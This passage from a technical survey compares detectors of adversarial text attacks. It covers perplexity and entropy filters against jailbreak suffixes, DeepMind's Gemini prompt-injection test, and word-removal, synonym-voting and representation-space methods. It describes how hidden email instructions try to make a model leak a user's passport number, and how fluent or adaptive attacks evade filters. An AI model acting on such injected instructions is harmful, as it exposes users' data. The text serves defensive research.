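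Attackers who keep editing after the label has changed, to get further from the decision boundary, usually make their texts easier to detect by perplexity. Yin and colleagues required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in its wrong answer on SST-2, and the AUC of perplexity against TextFooler rose from 72.4% to 80.6%. On AG News it rose from 91.1% to 93.9%. But on SNLI, where the required confidence was 70%, the AUC fell from 85.5% to 76.3% against the Pruthi attack and from 84.3% to 76.3% against TextBugger.

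### Google DeepMind's filter test

Some attacks on large language models append an optimised string to a prompt to make the model do something it would otherwise refuse. Because the string is a single block at the end of the prompt, a score computed over a window of text should work better on it than on scattered synonyms.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a perplexity filter against a related threat, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a malicious instruction in material, such as an email, that the model retrieves while working for a user. In a typical test, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email, and the hidden instruction tries to make Gemini send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter scores only the retrieved material and blocks it if its perplexity exceeds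 a threshold.

Three automated methods generated the attacks. One produces seemingly random tokens, and the other two write instructions in ordinary language. On Gemini 1.5, with the threshold set to flag at most 1% of ordinary emails, the filter caught 75% of the random-looking attacks on the Flash model and about 69% on the larger Pro model. On Pro it caught none of the attacks written in ordinary language. The filter worked best with a window of 20 tokens, and with that window it caught 81% of the random-looking attacks in one set of runs without flagging any ordinary email. These percentages may rest on few texts, since each method produced fewer than 20 attack texts in the team's later tests on Gemini 2.0.

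Those later tests show that the filter helps little when the attacker can choose a method, because fluent instructions contain no improbable wording for it to detect. With the threshold again set at a false positive rate of 1%, the most successful attack got the private information past the filter more than 90% of the time. The researchers had developed that attack against Gemini 2.0 with no filter in place, so an attacker would not need to know that the filter existed.

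Shi and colleagues call a false positive rate of 1% high, although studies of attacks on classifiers routinely allow 10%. They also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and might cause more false alarms. Their ordinary texts were emails, so they did not measure this. A threshold calibrated on emails may therefore not keep its 1% rate on a programmer's documents, and different kinds of text may need different thresholds.

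A well-built filter needs little or no extra computation, because the model already computes token probabilities as it processes a prompt.

### Detecting a lasting rise in uncertainty

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for the point in a prompt where the model's predictions change character. They measure entropy at each position:

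$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \log p(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model assigns most of the probability to one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. It is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 6.9 for a thousand. Perplexity depends on which token appears, while entropy depends only on the model's predictions before that token. An unexpected word in a predictable place therefore raises perplexity at once but can affect entropy only at later positions.

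The detector compares the user's prompt with the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every conversation. It works in four steps:

1. Calculate the entropy at each token of the system prompt. Take the median $\hat\mu$, and measure the spread as $\hat\sigma = 1.4826 \times \text{median}\,|H_i - \hat\mu|$. Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline.
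2. Express the entropy at each token of the user's prompt relative to that baseline, as $Z_t = (H_t - \hat\mu)/\hat\sigma$.
3. Keep a running sum that can never fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

4. Raise an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$, and take the token after the last zero as the start of the attack.

A larger constant $k$ makes the detector less sensitive, and $k$ is zero in the main tests. Statisticians call this kind of running sum CUSUM, a 1954 method for detecting a shift in a process.

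Suppose the values of $Z_t$ for a seven-token prompt are −0.5, 0.4, −0.8, 1.0, 1.5, 0.8 and 1.2. The running sum is then 0, 0.4, 0, 1.0, 2.5, 3.3 and 4.5. With a threshold of 4, the detector raises the alarm at the seventh token. The sum was last zero at the third token, so the detector places the start of the attack at the fourth. The third value cancelled the small rise at the second token, but the last four values, though none is extreme, together push the sum past the threshold.

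### A test that takes plain perplexity out of play

The test set contained 1,012 attacked prompts and 1,012 ordinary ones for each model. The attacked prompts were harmful requests with strings from five families of attack, several of which were designed to read fluently. Half of the ordinary prompts came from a multilingual collection of questions and half from a collection of instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the ordinary prompts so that their perplexities had the same distribution as those of three fluent attack families. Because of this matching, plain perplexity had an AUC between 46% and 51%, so the result is weak evidence of how well perplexity would detect attacks in ordinary traffic.

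The table compares the entropy detector with windowed perplexity on six open models from 2023 and 2024. For each model, windowed perplexity uses the window size with the best F1. All figures are percentages.

| Model | F1, windowed | F1, entropy | AUC, windowed | AUC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 74 | 82 | 77 | 88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 74 | 80 | 78 | 87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 77 | 77 | 85 | 82 |
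| Vicuna-13B | 77 | 80 | 84 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 85 | 91 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80 | 85 | 85 | 91 |

A detector that flagged every prompt in a balanced test set would have an F1 score of 67%, so the windowed score of 74% on LLaMA-2-7B is modest. The entropy detector scores clearly higher on both LLaMA models and the larger Qwen model, and about the same elsewhere.

Most of the detector's advantage comes from the running sum, not from entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the two parts separately on LLaMA-2-7B. A running sum of entropies scored an F1 of 81.8%, compared with 69.9% for flagging the single highest entropy. A running sum of ordinary negative log-probabilities, the quantities behind perplexity, did better, with an F1 of 87.4% and an AUC of 91.8%. They still used entropy in their other tests because, they argue, a system prompt provides a natural baseline for entropy but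 not for negative log-probability. Their result supports changing how detectors add up improbability along a prompt more than it supports replacing perplexity with entropy.

### Finding the altered part

An operator who knows where an attack begins can remove it and keep the rest of the prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore recorded where each alarm occurred on LLaMA-2-7B, at the threshold with the best F1. Of the prompts that set off the entropy detector, 79.6% were attacked prompts in which the alarms all occurred inside the appended string, and the other 20.5% were ordinary prompts.

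Whenever the detector flagged an attacked prompt, it did so in the right place. With windowed perplexity, between 31% and 76% of flagged attacked prompts had alarms only inside the string, depending on the window size. Many of the other alarms came from windows that covered the end of the request and the start of the string. These figures don't measure how many tokens separated the estimated start of the string from the true one.

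The 20.5% is the share of alarms that were false, which differs from the false positive rate, the share of ordinary prompts that were flagged. Combined with an F1 of about 82%, it implies that the detector caught roughly 84% of the attacked prompts and flagged about 22% of the ordinary ones. Few operators could refuse a fifth of their users' ordinary requests, so an alarm would have to lead to a closer check instead of a refusal.

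Alshaalan and Rodrigues used entropy scores to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a separate language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe and took about half a second per prompt. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks, sending only the high-entropy prompts cut calls to LLaMA Guard's first version by 42.2%. F1 stayed about the same, at 82% with the filter and 81% without it. Precision rose from 77% to 81%, while the share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%. Calls to the second version fell by 33.8%. They chose the entropy thresholds using results from the same stream, so the reductions could be smaller on new traffic.

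### Unfamiliar attacks and unusual prompts

The detector lost its lead over windowed perplexity when it was tested on a family of attacks that had not been used to set its threshold. Its average F1 was between 45% and 49%, compared with 47% to 51% for windowed perplexity. Its scores were lower than before partly because these tests had more ordinary prompts (1,012) than attacks (100 to 312). The comparison also favours windowed perplexity, which could use its best window size for each test. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that the detector's advantage in the main test would carry over to a new attack.

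When Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced the ordinary prompts with unusual but harmless ones, whose perplexities were about three times as high, the entropy detector's average F1 across the six models stayed at about 82%, while that of windowed perplexity fell from 77% to 74%. This is relevant to the warning about code and mathematics in the Gemini test, because a prompt that is improbable throughout need not contain a change. But the researchers set new thresholds for each group of prompts and used questions and instructions in several languages, so the experiment does not show how well one fixed threshold would work on a page of code.

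The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't reveal. The tests cover only strings added at the end of a prompt, not instructions hidden in retrieved material, which were the threat in the Gemini test. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might look for strings that keep entropy steady.

### How suspicious attacked texts look to people

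Whether an attack needs to look natural depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to get an insult past a filter needs readers to understand it, but may not care whether they notice the odd spelling. A fake review or a phishing email has to get past the filter and also look as if an ordinary person wrote it. Readers normally see only the altered version, so it can differ noticeably from the original as long as it doesn't make them suspect tampering.

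The best-documented tests of whether readers notice altered wording are in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Judges saw an even mix of original film-review sentences and versions altered by TextFooler, and decided whether a computer had changed each one. They correctly picked out 69.2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ten people judged each sentence, and the table shows how many thought each of six examples was computer-altered.

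| Part of the change | Original | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| "supporting characters" → "favours qualities" | 1 | 7 |
| "created a beautiful canvas" → "fabricated a sumptuous canvas" | 0 | 6 |
| "sight gags" → "viewpoint gags" | 2 | 6 |
| "see how insufferable" → "suppose how intolerable" | 1 | 5 |
| "rather special" → "rather singular" | 1 | 1 |
| "heavy irish brogue" → "tremendous irish brogue" | 5 | 5 |

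The attacks in the last two rows escaped notice for different reasons. "Singular" is a natural replacement for "special", so nearly everybody accepted both versions. In the other sentence, half the judges suspected even the original, which calls the film "a formula family tearjerker" and mentions its "saccharine thrust". The attacked version drew no more suspicion, even though it contained the ungrammatical "a formula families tearjerker".

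A yes-or-no question hides differences in how suspicious sentences look unless many people judge every sentence. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras therefore asked people to rate each sentence's suspiciousness on a graded scale. The study covers one misspelling attack (Pruthi) and three word-level attacks (Genetic, TextFooler and BAE). They compared the ratings with people's ability to detect machine-made alterations, then trained regression models to predict the ratings and tested the models on held-out sentences.

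A defender could use predicted suspicion scores to decide which texts a person should review, but the scores are equally useful to an attacker. In a small experiment, Tonni and colleagues added them to the attack process and obtained texts that looked less suspicious. Attack software could therefore check suspicion automatically, along with grammar and similarity of meaning.

Tonni and colleagues open with an attack that changes "graced with the kind of social texture" to "gaced with the kind of social texture", which they expect most readers to take for an ordinary typing mistake. TextFooler's version of the same sentence looks much stranger, beginning "complied with" and ending with "usa childish comedies". Yet when Yin and colleagues tested perplexity on the film reviews in SST-2, it detected the two attacks about equally well, with an AUC of 71.9% for the misspellings and 72.4% for TextFooler.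 Readers can excuse "gaced" because people make such slips often, but perplexity measures only how improbable the text is.

Language models and readers probably disagree in the opposite direction about the attacks on Gemini that were written in ordinary language. Perplexity-based detection flagged none of them on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a person who found instructions in an email to send somebody's passport number to a stranger would have good reason to be suspicious, however fluent the wording.

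## How predictions react when words are removed or replaced

A fluent substitute can escape both a word-frequency check and a perplexity filter. But the changed prediction still depends on that word, so removing or replacing it should change the model's output a lot. In ordinary text, several words usually support the label, so removing one should have less effect. Several detectors therefore alter the text, run the target model again and measure how much its output changes. FGWS does this for rare words, while the methods below alter words of any frequency.

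### Scoring each word by removing it

Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, remove each word in turn and measure how firmly the classifier keeps its answer. They call the result the word-level differential reaction, or WDR:

$$\text{WDR}(x_i) = f(x_{\setminus i})_{y^*} - \max_{y \neq y^*} f(x_{\setminus i})_y$$

Here $y^*$ is the label that the classifier gives to the full text, $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word $i$ replaced by an "unknown" symbol, and $f(\cdot)_y$ is the classifier's score for label $y$ before softmax. The WDR is positive if the classifier still predicts $y^*$ without the word and negative if the prediction changes. The formula compares the score of $y^*$ only with the highest score among the other labels, so it works for any number of labels.

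In their example, an attack on a negative film review changes the label to positive by replacing "the worst trash" with "the tough trash" and "a sick joke" with "a silly joke". The table shows the classifier's scores for both versions with one word removed at a time. WDR is the negative score minus the positive score for the original, and the positive score minus the negative score for the attacked version. Rounding explains differences of 0.01.

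| Word removed | Original, negative | Original, positive | Original, WDR | Attacked, negative | Attacked, positive | Attacked, WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 | −3.46 | 6.89 | −1.85 | 2.17 | 4.02 |
| worst / tough | 1.68 | −1.75 | 3.43 | 2.14 | −1.50 | −3.64 |
| sick / silly | 3.34 | −3.42 | 6.76 | 1.38 | −1.37 | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 3.40 | −3.45 | 6.86 | −0.31 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
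| realized | 3.41 | −3.47 | 6.89 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 2.43 |

With two labels, softmax turns a gap of $g$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-g})$. The classifier therefore gives the attacked review about a 98% probability of being positive, and removing "tough" lowers this to under 3%. When "worst" is removed from the original review, the probability of a negative label is still 97%.

Removing "absolutely", a word the attack did not change, lowers the gap by 3.23 in the attacked review but by only 0.03 in the original. At least in this example, the prediction on the attacked text is sensitive to more than the words that the attack replaced.

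### From scores to a detector

To turn the scores into a decision, Mosca and colleagues train a second classifier in these steps:

1. Attack each text in a collection, so that the collection has equal numbers of original and attacked texts.
2. Compute the WDR of every word in every text.
3. Sort each text's scores and add zeros at the end, so that all the lists have the same length.
4. Train a classifier to separate the lists of attacked texts from those of ordinary texts.

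Sorting the scores discards the words and their positions, so the detector learns only what the set of scores looks like for an attacked text. The choice of classifier hardly mattered, as six types had F1 scores between 90.4% and 92.4%. Mosca and colleagues chose the best, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

They then tested whether a detector trained in one setting works in others. The next table shows results for a detector trained on 3,000 IMDb reviews, half of them attacked by PWWS to mislead DistilBERT. They did not retrain it for any other row. The F1 scores, in percent, average the results for attacked and ordinary texts. Rotten Tomatoes is a collection of short film reviews.

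| Target model | Dataset | Attack | F1, WDR | F1, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | IMDb | PWWS | 92.1 | 89.5 |
| BERT | IMDb | PWWS | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| LSTM | IMDb | PWWS | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Convolutional network | IMDb | PWWS | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| DistilBERT | AG News | PWWS | 93.1 | 89.5 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 74.1 | 78.9 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | TextFooler | 94.2 | 86.0 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | Genetic, improved | 88.5 | 83.8 |
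| DistilBERT | IMDb | BAE | 88.0 | 65.6 |
| BERT | Yelp | PWWS | 89.4 | 91.2 |
| BERT | Yelp | TextFooler | 95.9 | 90.5 |

The WDR detector transferred well to other attacks and to news texts, but less well to the two older kinds of network. When the results include a second WDR detector trained on AG News, WDR scored lower than FGWS in only 5 of 28 comparisons and averaged 9 points higher. Most of that lead comes from the six comparisons using BAE, an attack that FGWS is known to detect poorly. In the other 22, WDR's average lead is about 3 points.

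To find out which scores the detector relies on, Mosca and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. The first three scores in the sorted list mattered most, and negative scores made the detector more likely to report an attack. The later scores had no clear order of importance. Mosca and colleagues suggest that attacks usually need to replace only two or three words, so the rest of the list carries little information.

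The paper describes the list as sorted by magnitude, with the largest score first, but it is unclear whether this ignores minus signs. If it does, the word "tough" in the attacked review, which scores −3.64, could come after untouched words whose removal leaves the gap near its starting value of 4.02. The explanation makes most sense if the most negative scores come first.

### Ordinary texts that depend on one word

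Removing a word can change the prediction for some ordinary texts, just as it can for attacked ones. If a review reads only "a dull film", removing "dull" leaves a classifier with almost no evidence, and its prediction may well change. The word then gets a negative score although nobody has edited the text.

Mosca and colleagues attribute the detector's weak results on Rotten Tomatoes to the fact that a single word in these reviews can matter as much as an adversarial replacement. The detector still caught 85.1% of PWWS attacks there, so the problem is mainly false alarms. In a balanced test, that detection rate and an F1 of 74.1% imply that it flagged roughly 36% of the ordinary reviews. On IMDb, it wrongly flagged about 10%.

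AG News items average only 38 words, yet the same detector scored 93.1% on them, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The reason is probably that many words in a news item indicate its topic, while a short review may express its opinion in one adjective. Training on shorter texts didn't solve the problem either, since the detector trained on AG News scored 75.8% on the same reviews.

Lowering the detector's threshold catches more attacks but quickly raises false alarms. On IMDb, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.15 raised the share of PWWS attacks caught from 95.2% to 98.4%, and the share of ordinary reviews flagged from 10.5% to 17.7%. Mosca and colleagues describe the drawback as small because F1 fell by only about two points, but they measured F1 on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary reviews.

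### Voting over altered copies

Replacing a word with a synonym changes a text less than removing it. An ordinary negative review is still negative if "dull" becomes "boring". Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, use random synonym replacement to detect attacks. They argue that the replacements in an attack mislead the classifier in combination, so randomly changing some of them often undoes the effect.

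They first tested this on 1,000 news texts that a convolutional network classified correctly. When they hid 40% of the words at random, the network still classified more than 90% of the ordinary texts correctly. Hiding the same share of words in versions attacked by TextFooler restored the correct answer in about half of them. Replacing words with random synonyms instead restored the correct answer in more of the attacked texts and caused fewer errors on the ordinary ones. A related detector, covered in the next section, measures the model's uncertainty under random masking.

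The detector based on synonyms works as follows:

1. Exclude the most frequent words in the training set, such as "the", from replacement.
2. Choose a fixed share of the remaining words at random, 60% for short texts and 80% for long reviews, and replace each with a random synonym from WordNet or a nearby word in a vector space.
3. Repeat this to make $k$ altered copies. In the main experiments, $k$ is 25.
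4. Add up the classifier's scores over all the copies and take the label with the highest total:

$$\bar{y}_v = \arg\max_y \sum_{j=1}^{k} f(x_j)_y$$

5. Flag the text if $\bar{y}_v$ differs from the label of the unaltered text, and use $\bar{y}_v$ as the corrected label.

In one example, TextFooler changed a technology item about a browser flaw so that the network labelled it world news with 54.2% confidence. A vote over copies of the altered text, each with some words randomly replaced, gave "science and technology" 93.6%. The copies are poor English, and one has the phrase "blue users at risk". Two of the random replacements in that copy happened to restore original words, turning "hallmarks" back into "features" and "weakness" back into "flaw".

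Such restorations are more likely when the attack and the detector use the same synonym lists. All five attacks tested substitute synonyms, so the results may be worse against attacks such as BAE that get their words from other sources.

Wang and colleagues tested three classifiers on each of three datasets. Averaged over the five attacks, the vote's F1 score ranged from 89.8% to 96.5%, compared with 78.6% to 91.8% for FGWS. The vote scored higher in all nine combinations of classifier and dataset. On IMDb, the attacks had lowered BERT's accuracy to an average of 14.6%, and the corrected labels raised it to 88.7%. Accuracy on ordinary texts never fell by more than 0.9 points.

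They also let the attacks query the classifier and detector as one system, which is a harder test. The next table shows the network's percentage accuracy on AG News under these attacks. PSO is a word-level attack that uses a swarm-based search, and HLA needs only the predicted label.

| Defence | Genetic | PWWS | PSO | TextFooler | HLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 37.1 | 36.4 | 34.8 | 41.9 |
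| FGWS | 48.3 | 45.4 | 42.7 | 50.7 | 50.9 |
| Random substitution and vote | 83.3 | 81.4 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 89.4 |

FGWS lost most of its effectiveness, probably because the search could choose common substitutes. The vote held up much better. Wang and colleagues think its randomness hinders the search, since the same text can get a slightly different result each time. An attacker could reduce that randomness by repeating each query and averaging the results, but this would take many more queries. The experiment ran existing attacks against the combined system, so it doesn't show how well the vote would resist an attack designed to defeat it.

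### Adding up the words' contributions

Mosca and colleagues score each word separately, and their detector has to learn which combinations are suspicious. Ali, Khan and colleagues (2023) instead built a detector, *Con-Detect*, that combines the words' contributions to the prediction into one cumulative contribution score for the whole text. This score is generally higher for attacked texts than for ordinary ones, which Ali and colleagues attribute to attacks making as few edits as possible.

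The detector needs no attacked examples and no retraining of the classifier. Ali and colleagues tested it against the TextBugger, TextFooler and PWWS attacks on film reviews, news topics and fake news, using five types of classifier, from simple networks to BERT. The tests included attackers who did not know of the detector, attackers who did, and attackers who adapted to it.

*Con-Detect* cut the success rate of attacks from 100% to zero in the best cases but only to about 70% in the worst. Even in the worst cases, the attacks needed twice as many queries and changed 50% more words. The extra queries are a modest obstacle for an attacker who can automate them. The extra edits may matter more, because they leave more for other detectors to find and make the meaning harder to preserve. Mosca and colleagues had expected attackers to respond similarly to word-removal scores, by no longer relying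 on a few words to change the output. They left tests of adaptive attacks to future work.

### Movement inside the model

Removing a word also changes the model's internal representation of the text, and this change may be visible even when the label stays the same. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure it directly. They represent a text $T$ by the average of its tokens' hidden states in the last layer, written $e(T)$. They then hide one word at a time behind a mask symbol, recompute the average as $\tilde{e}_k$, and calculate the word's sensitivity:

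$$s_k = 1 - \frac{e(T) \cdot \tilde{e}_k}{\lVert e(T) \rVert \, \lVert \tilde{e}_k \rVert}$$

The sensitivity is zero if masking a word leaves the direction of the representation unchanged, and it grows the more the direction changes. In one example, an attack changes "severely awful" to "severely terrible". Masking "awful" in the original gives a sensitivity of 0.014, and masking "terrible" in the attacked version gives 0.028.

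To save computation, GPS masks only the 20 words that seem most important to the prediction. Ranking words by the model's gradients with respect to each word worked best. A BiLSTM then takes the importance and sensitivity scores in text order, with zeros for words that GPS did not mask, and predicts whether the text was attacked.

Tuck and Verma tested every combination of three datasets (IMDb, AG News and Yelp), three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug) and two target models (RoBERTa and the newer DeBERTa). For each of the 18 combinations, they used 5,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing, and the target model had misclassified every attacked text.

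On average, attacked texts were 1.89 times as sensitive to masking as ordinary ones, although about one experiment in nine showed no increase. The ratio was 1.93 when GPS masked the words with the largest gradients and 1.88 when it masked words at random. Because these ratios are so close, the overall increase is not evidence that edited words are more sensitive than their neighbours. This fits the earlier example, in which "absolutely" became influential after the attack even though the attack had not changed it.

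Choosing the right words still made a large difference to detection. The table shows percent accuracy for each attack, averaged over the six configurations. TextShield is an earlier detector that combines several gradient-based importance measures, and the sharpness detector measures how steeply the model's loss can rise around a text.

| Attack | GPS, random words | GPS, gradients | TextShield | Sharpness |
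|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 71.0 | 83.2 | 81.0 | 85.1 |
| TextFooler | 78.3 | 89.4 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
| DeepWordBug | 83.4 | 92.9 | 85.4 | 84.9 |

Part of the gap between the first two columns may come from the importance scores themselves. Random selection gives every masked word an importance of one, so the BiLSTM loses the information in those scores as well as a good choice of words to mask. Tuck and Verma describe GPS as more than 85% accurate, which is true of its overall average (88.5%). However, accuracy was below 85% in 5 of the 18 configurations, with a low of 75.5%.

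### Letter edits and transfer between attacks

For word-level attacks, GPS was more accurate when its ranking put the edited words near the top. The rank correlation between ranking quality and accuracy was 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler. For DeepWordBug, which edits letters, the correlation was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

On IMDb, masking random words was enough to detect DeepWordBug with about 93% accuracy, only three points less than with gradients, possibly because DeepWordBug spreads its edits widely. If it alters a fifth of a review's words, as it did on average in the benchmark of Asthana and colleagues, 20 random words will include about four altered ones. Tuck and Verma conclude that detection works differently for letter edits but don't establish how.

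A detector's performance also depends on the attack used to train it. In the next table, each row is a detector trained on one attack, and the columns show its F1 score, in percent, on each of the three attacks. The target model is RoBERTa, and the texts come from IMDb and Yelp.

| Trained on | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90.4 | 83.9 | 91.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 87.5 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
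| DeepWordBug | 87.5 | 64.9 | 94.3 |

The detector trained on TextFooler was nearly as good against BERT-Attack as the one trained on BERT-Attack itself. The detector trained on DeepWordBug scored only 64.9% against BERT-Attack, slightly below the 67% that flagging every text would score. Tuck and Verma attribute this to DeepWordBug being easier to detect, so training on it would teach the detector too little about harder attacks. The same detector did well against TextFooler, which also replaces words, so the difference between changing letters and replacing words can't fully explain the low score.

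Changing the dataset did less harm. When trained on Yelp, GPS scored 88.3% on Yelp and 87.8% on IMDb, while the sharpness detector fell from 91.3% to 75.5%. When trained on IMDb, GPS fell from 90.2% on IMDb to 85.5% on Yelp. Training GPS on RoBERTa and testing it on DeBERTa lowered its score from 88.6% to 82.7%.

### Access and cost

A company that rents a classifier through an online service can't read its hidden states, and it may pay for every call. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, therefore designed a detector that needs only two calls to the target model. It works in four steps:

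1. Run a separate, publicly available model that has learned to spot replaced tokens, and get the probability that each token in the text is a replacement.
2. Mask the most suspicious tokens.
3. Run the target model on the original and masked texts.
4. Square the change in the probability of the original label and flag the text if the result exceeds a threshold.

The separate model needs no training on attacks. Its developers trained it on ordinary text in which another language model had replaced some tokens with plausible alternatives, and word-level attacks make similar changes.

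The table compares the requirements of four detectors. The last two columns apply to texts of average length in AG News (38 words) and IMDb (227 words).

| Method | Access to the target model | Attacked training examples | Calls for $n$ words | 38 words | 227 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-removal scores | Scores for all labels | Yes | $n+1$ | 39 | 228 |
| Substitution and vote, 25 copies | Scores for all labels | No | 26 | 26 | 26 |
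| GPS, 20 masked words | Gradients and hidden states | Yes | 21, plus a gradient calculation | 21 | 21 |
| RTD-Guard | Probability of the predicted label | No | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Two of these methods can run with fewer calls. The vote's accuracy levelled off at about ten copies, which would take 11 calls. GPS kept more than 98% of its performance with five masked words instead of 50, so six calls and the gradient calculation may be enough. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues describe VoteTRANS, a 2023 detector that also votes over synonym substitutions but makes several for each word, so its number of calls is a multiple of $n$.

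Methods that train on attacked texts require running the attacks first, though one set of examples can serve several settings. Methods without such training still need suitable parameters. Wang and colleagues studied theirs against TextFooler, and RTD-Guard takes its threshold from validation texts.

Tuck and Verma suggest that an operator who can't inspect the target model could use gradients from a substitute model instead. Those gradients would only rank the words, and GPS would still need the target model's hidden states to measure sensitivity.

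Zhu and colleagues also object to choosing words by their importance. An attacker ranks words by their effect on the correct label, while a defender sees only the wrong label the attack produced and may rank the words differently. In their tests, the separate model found edited words better than gradients did. Gradients can still help when the label is wrong, however. GPS also ranks words by the predicted label, and on Yelp reviews with six or fewer edits, its top 20 words included more than 80% of the edited ones.

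RTD-Guard looks for tokens that don't fit their context, so the separate model may overlook a substitute that fits the sentence well. Masking other words may then leave the wrong prediction in place. Removing every word in turn requires far more calls, but it tests the substitute however natural it looks.

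## Where attacked texts lie in the model's representation space

Some detectors expose an attack by masking words and running the model again. Others examine the numbers that the model computes from the text as received.

A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes for a text before it gives an answer. In BERT's last layer, the list has 768 numbers, which are the text's coordinates in a 768-dimensional space. Training pulls texts with the same label together. Film reviews, for example, form a positive and a negative cluster, and the classifier's final step draws a boundary between them.

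Several detectors rely on the claim that attacked texts fall where training texts are sparse. For example, an attack that changes a negative review's label must move the review to the positive side of the model's decision boundary. But the text is still a negative review with a few odd words in it, so it is unlikely to land in the middle of the positive cluster.

### Robust density estimation

Yoo and colleagues turned this claim into a detector called robust density estimation, or RDE. It needs the classifier's training texts but no attacked ones, and it works in four steps:

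1. Run about 8,000 training texts through the classifier and record each text's features, the 768 numbers from the last layer.
2. Reduce the 768 numbers to 100 with kernel PCA, a method that keeps the patterns in which the texts differ most, including curved ones.
3. For each label, discard the outliers and fit a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve.
4. For a new text, calculate how probable its features are under the Gaussian of the label that the classifier predicts. Flag the text if this value is low.

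Apart from a factor that is constant for each label, the Gaussian for label $k$ gives features $z$ the density

$$p(z \mid y=k) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\right)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average of the label's training texts and $\Sigma_k$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. Suppose there are only two features, both averaging zero, with a standard deviation of 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A text at (5, 0) is one standard deviation from the average. A text at (0, 2) is closer in plain distance but four standard deviations away, and its density is about 1,800 times lower.

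Kernel PCA solves a numerical problem by dropping the dimensions in which the training texts hardly vary. Yoo and colleagues found variances of about $10^{-12}$ in some of the 768 dimensions. Since the formula divides by the variance, an error of only 0.001 in the estimated average in one of these dimensions would add a million to the squared distance.

A different problem is that a few outliers in the training texts can pull the average towards them and stretch the covariance. RDE therefore uses the minimum covariance determinant, a method from 1984. It looks for the subset of texts, by default slightly more than half, that fits into the smallest volume, and estimates the Gaussian from that subset.

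The table compares RDE with a plain Gaussian, which has neither of these corrections. It shows the AUC, in percent, for attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | TextFooler, plain | TextFooler, RDE | PWWS, plain | PWWS, RDE | BAE, plain | BAE, RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.5 | 97.7 | 92.4 | 95.2 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| AG News | 93.5 | 96.9 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 92.8 | 96.9 |
| Yelp | 66.5 | 96.4 | 66.9 | 94.9 | 67.5 | 96.2 |
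| SST-2 | 79.8 | 87.7 | 78.4 | 86.6 | 76.8 | 81.0 |

The corrections mattered most on Yelp. With RoBERTa as the target, the plain Gaussian reached 96.3% against TextFooler on the same dataset, so its weaker performance with BERT was probably due to BERT's features rather than the reviews.

RDE had a higher AUC than the plain Gaussian, perplexity and the frequency-based detector FGWS in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. The exception was PWWS against BERT on SST-2, where FGWS was ahead by 0.1 points. On the longer texts, RDE detected BAE attacks no less reliably than the other attacks, although FGWS often misses BAE's fluent substitutes.

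RDE detects attacks somewhat less well than its AUC suggests. At a false positive rate of 10%, FGWS caught more attacks than RDE in five of the 30 combinations, all involving PWWS. On SST-2 with BERT, FGWS caught 79.9% of attacks and RDE caught 54.3%, although their AUCs were practically equal.

RDE also works on misspellings. On 3,000 texts altered by the Pruthi attack, its AUC was between 90.9% and 92.9%, compared with 55.0% to 71.3% for perplexity.

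### Local intrinsic dimensionality

RDE describes all the texts with one label by a single shape. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, depends only on a text's nearest neighbours. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle roughly quadruples the number of points inside it, and in $d$ dimensions the number grows by a factor of $2^d$. LID reverses this reasoning and estimates $d$ from the distances to the neighbours:

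$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the distance from the text $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, and $k$ is the number of neighbours.

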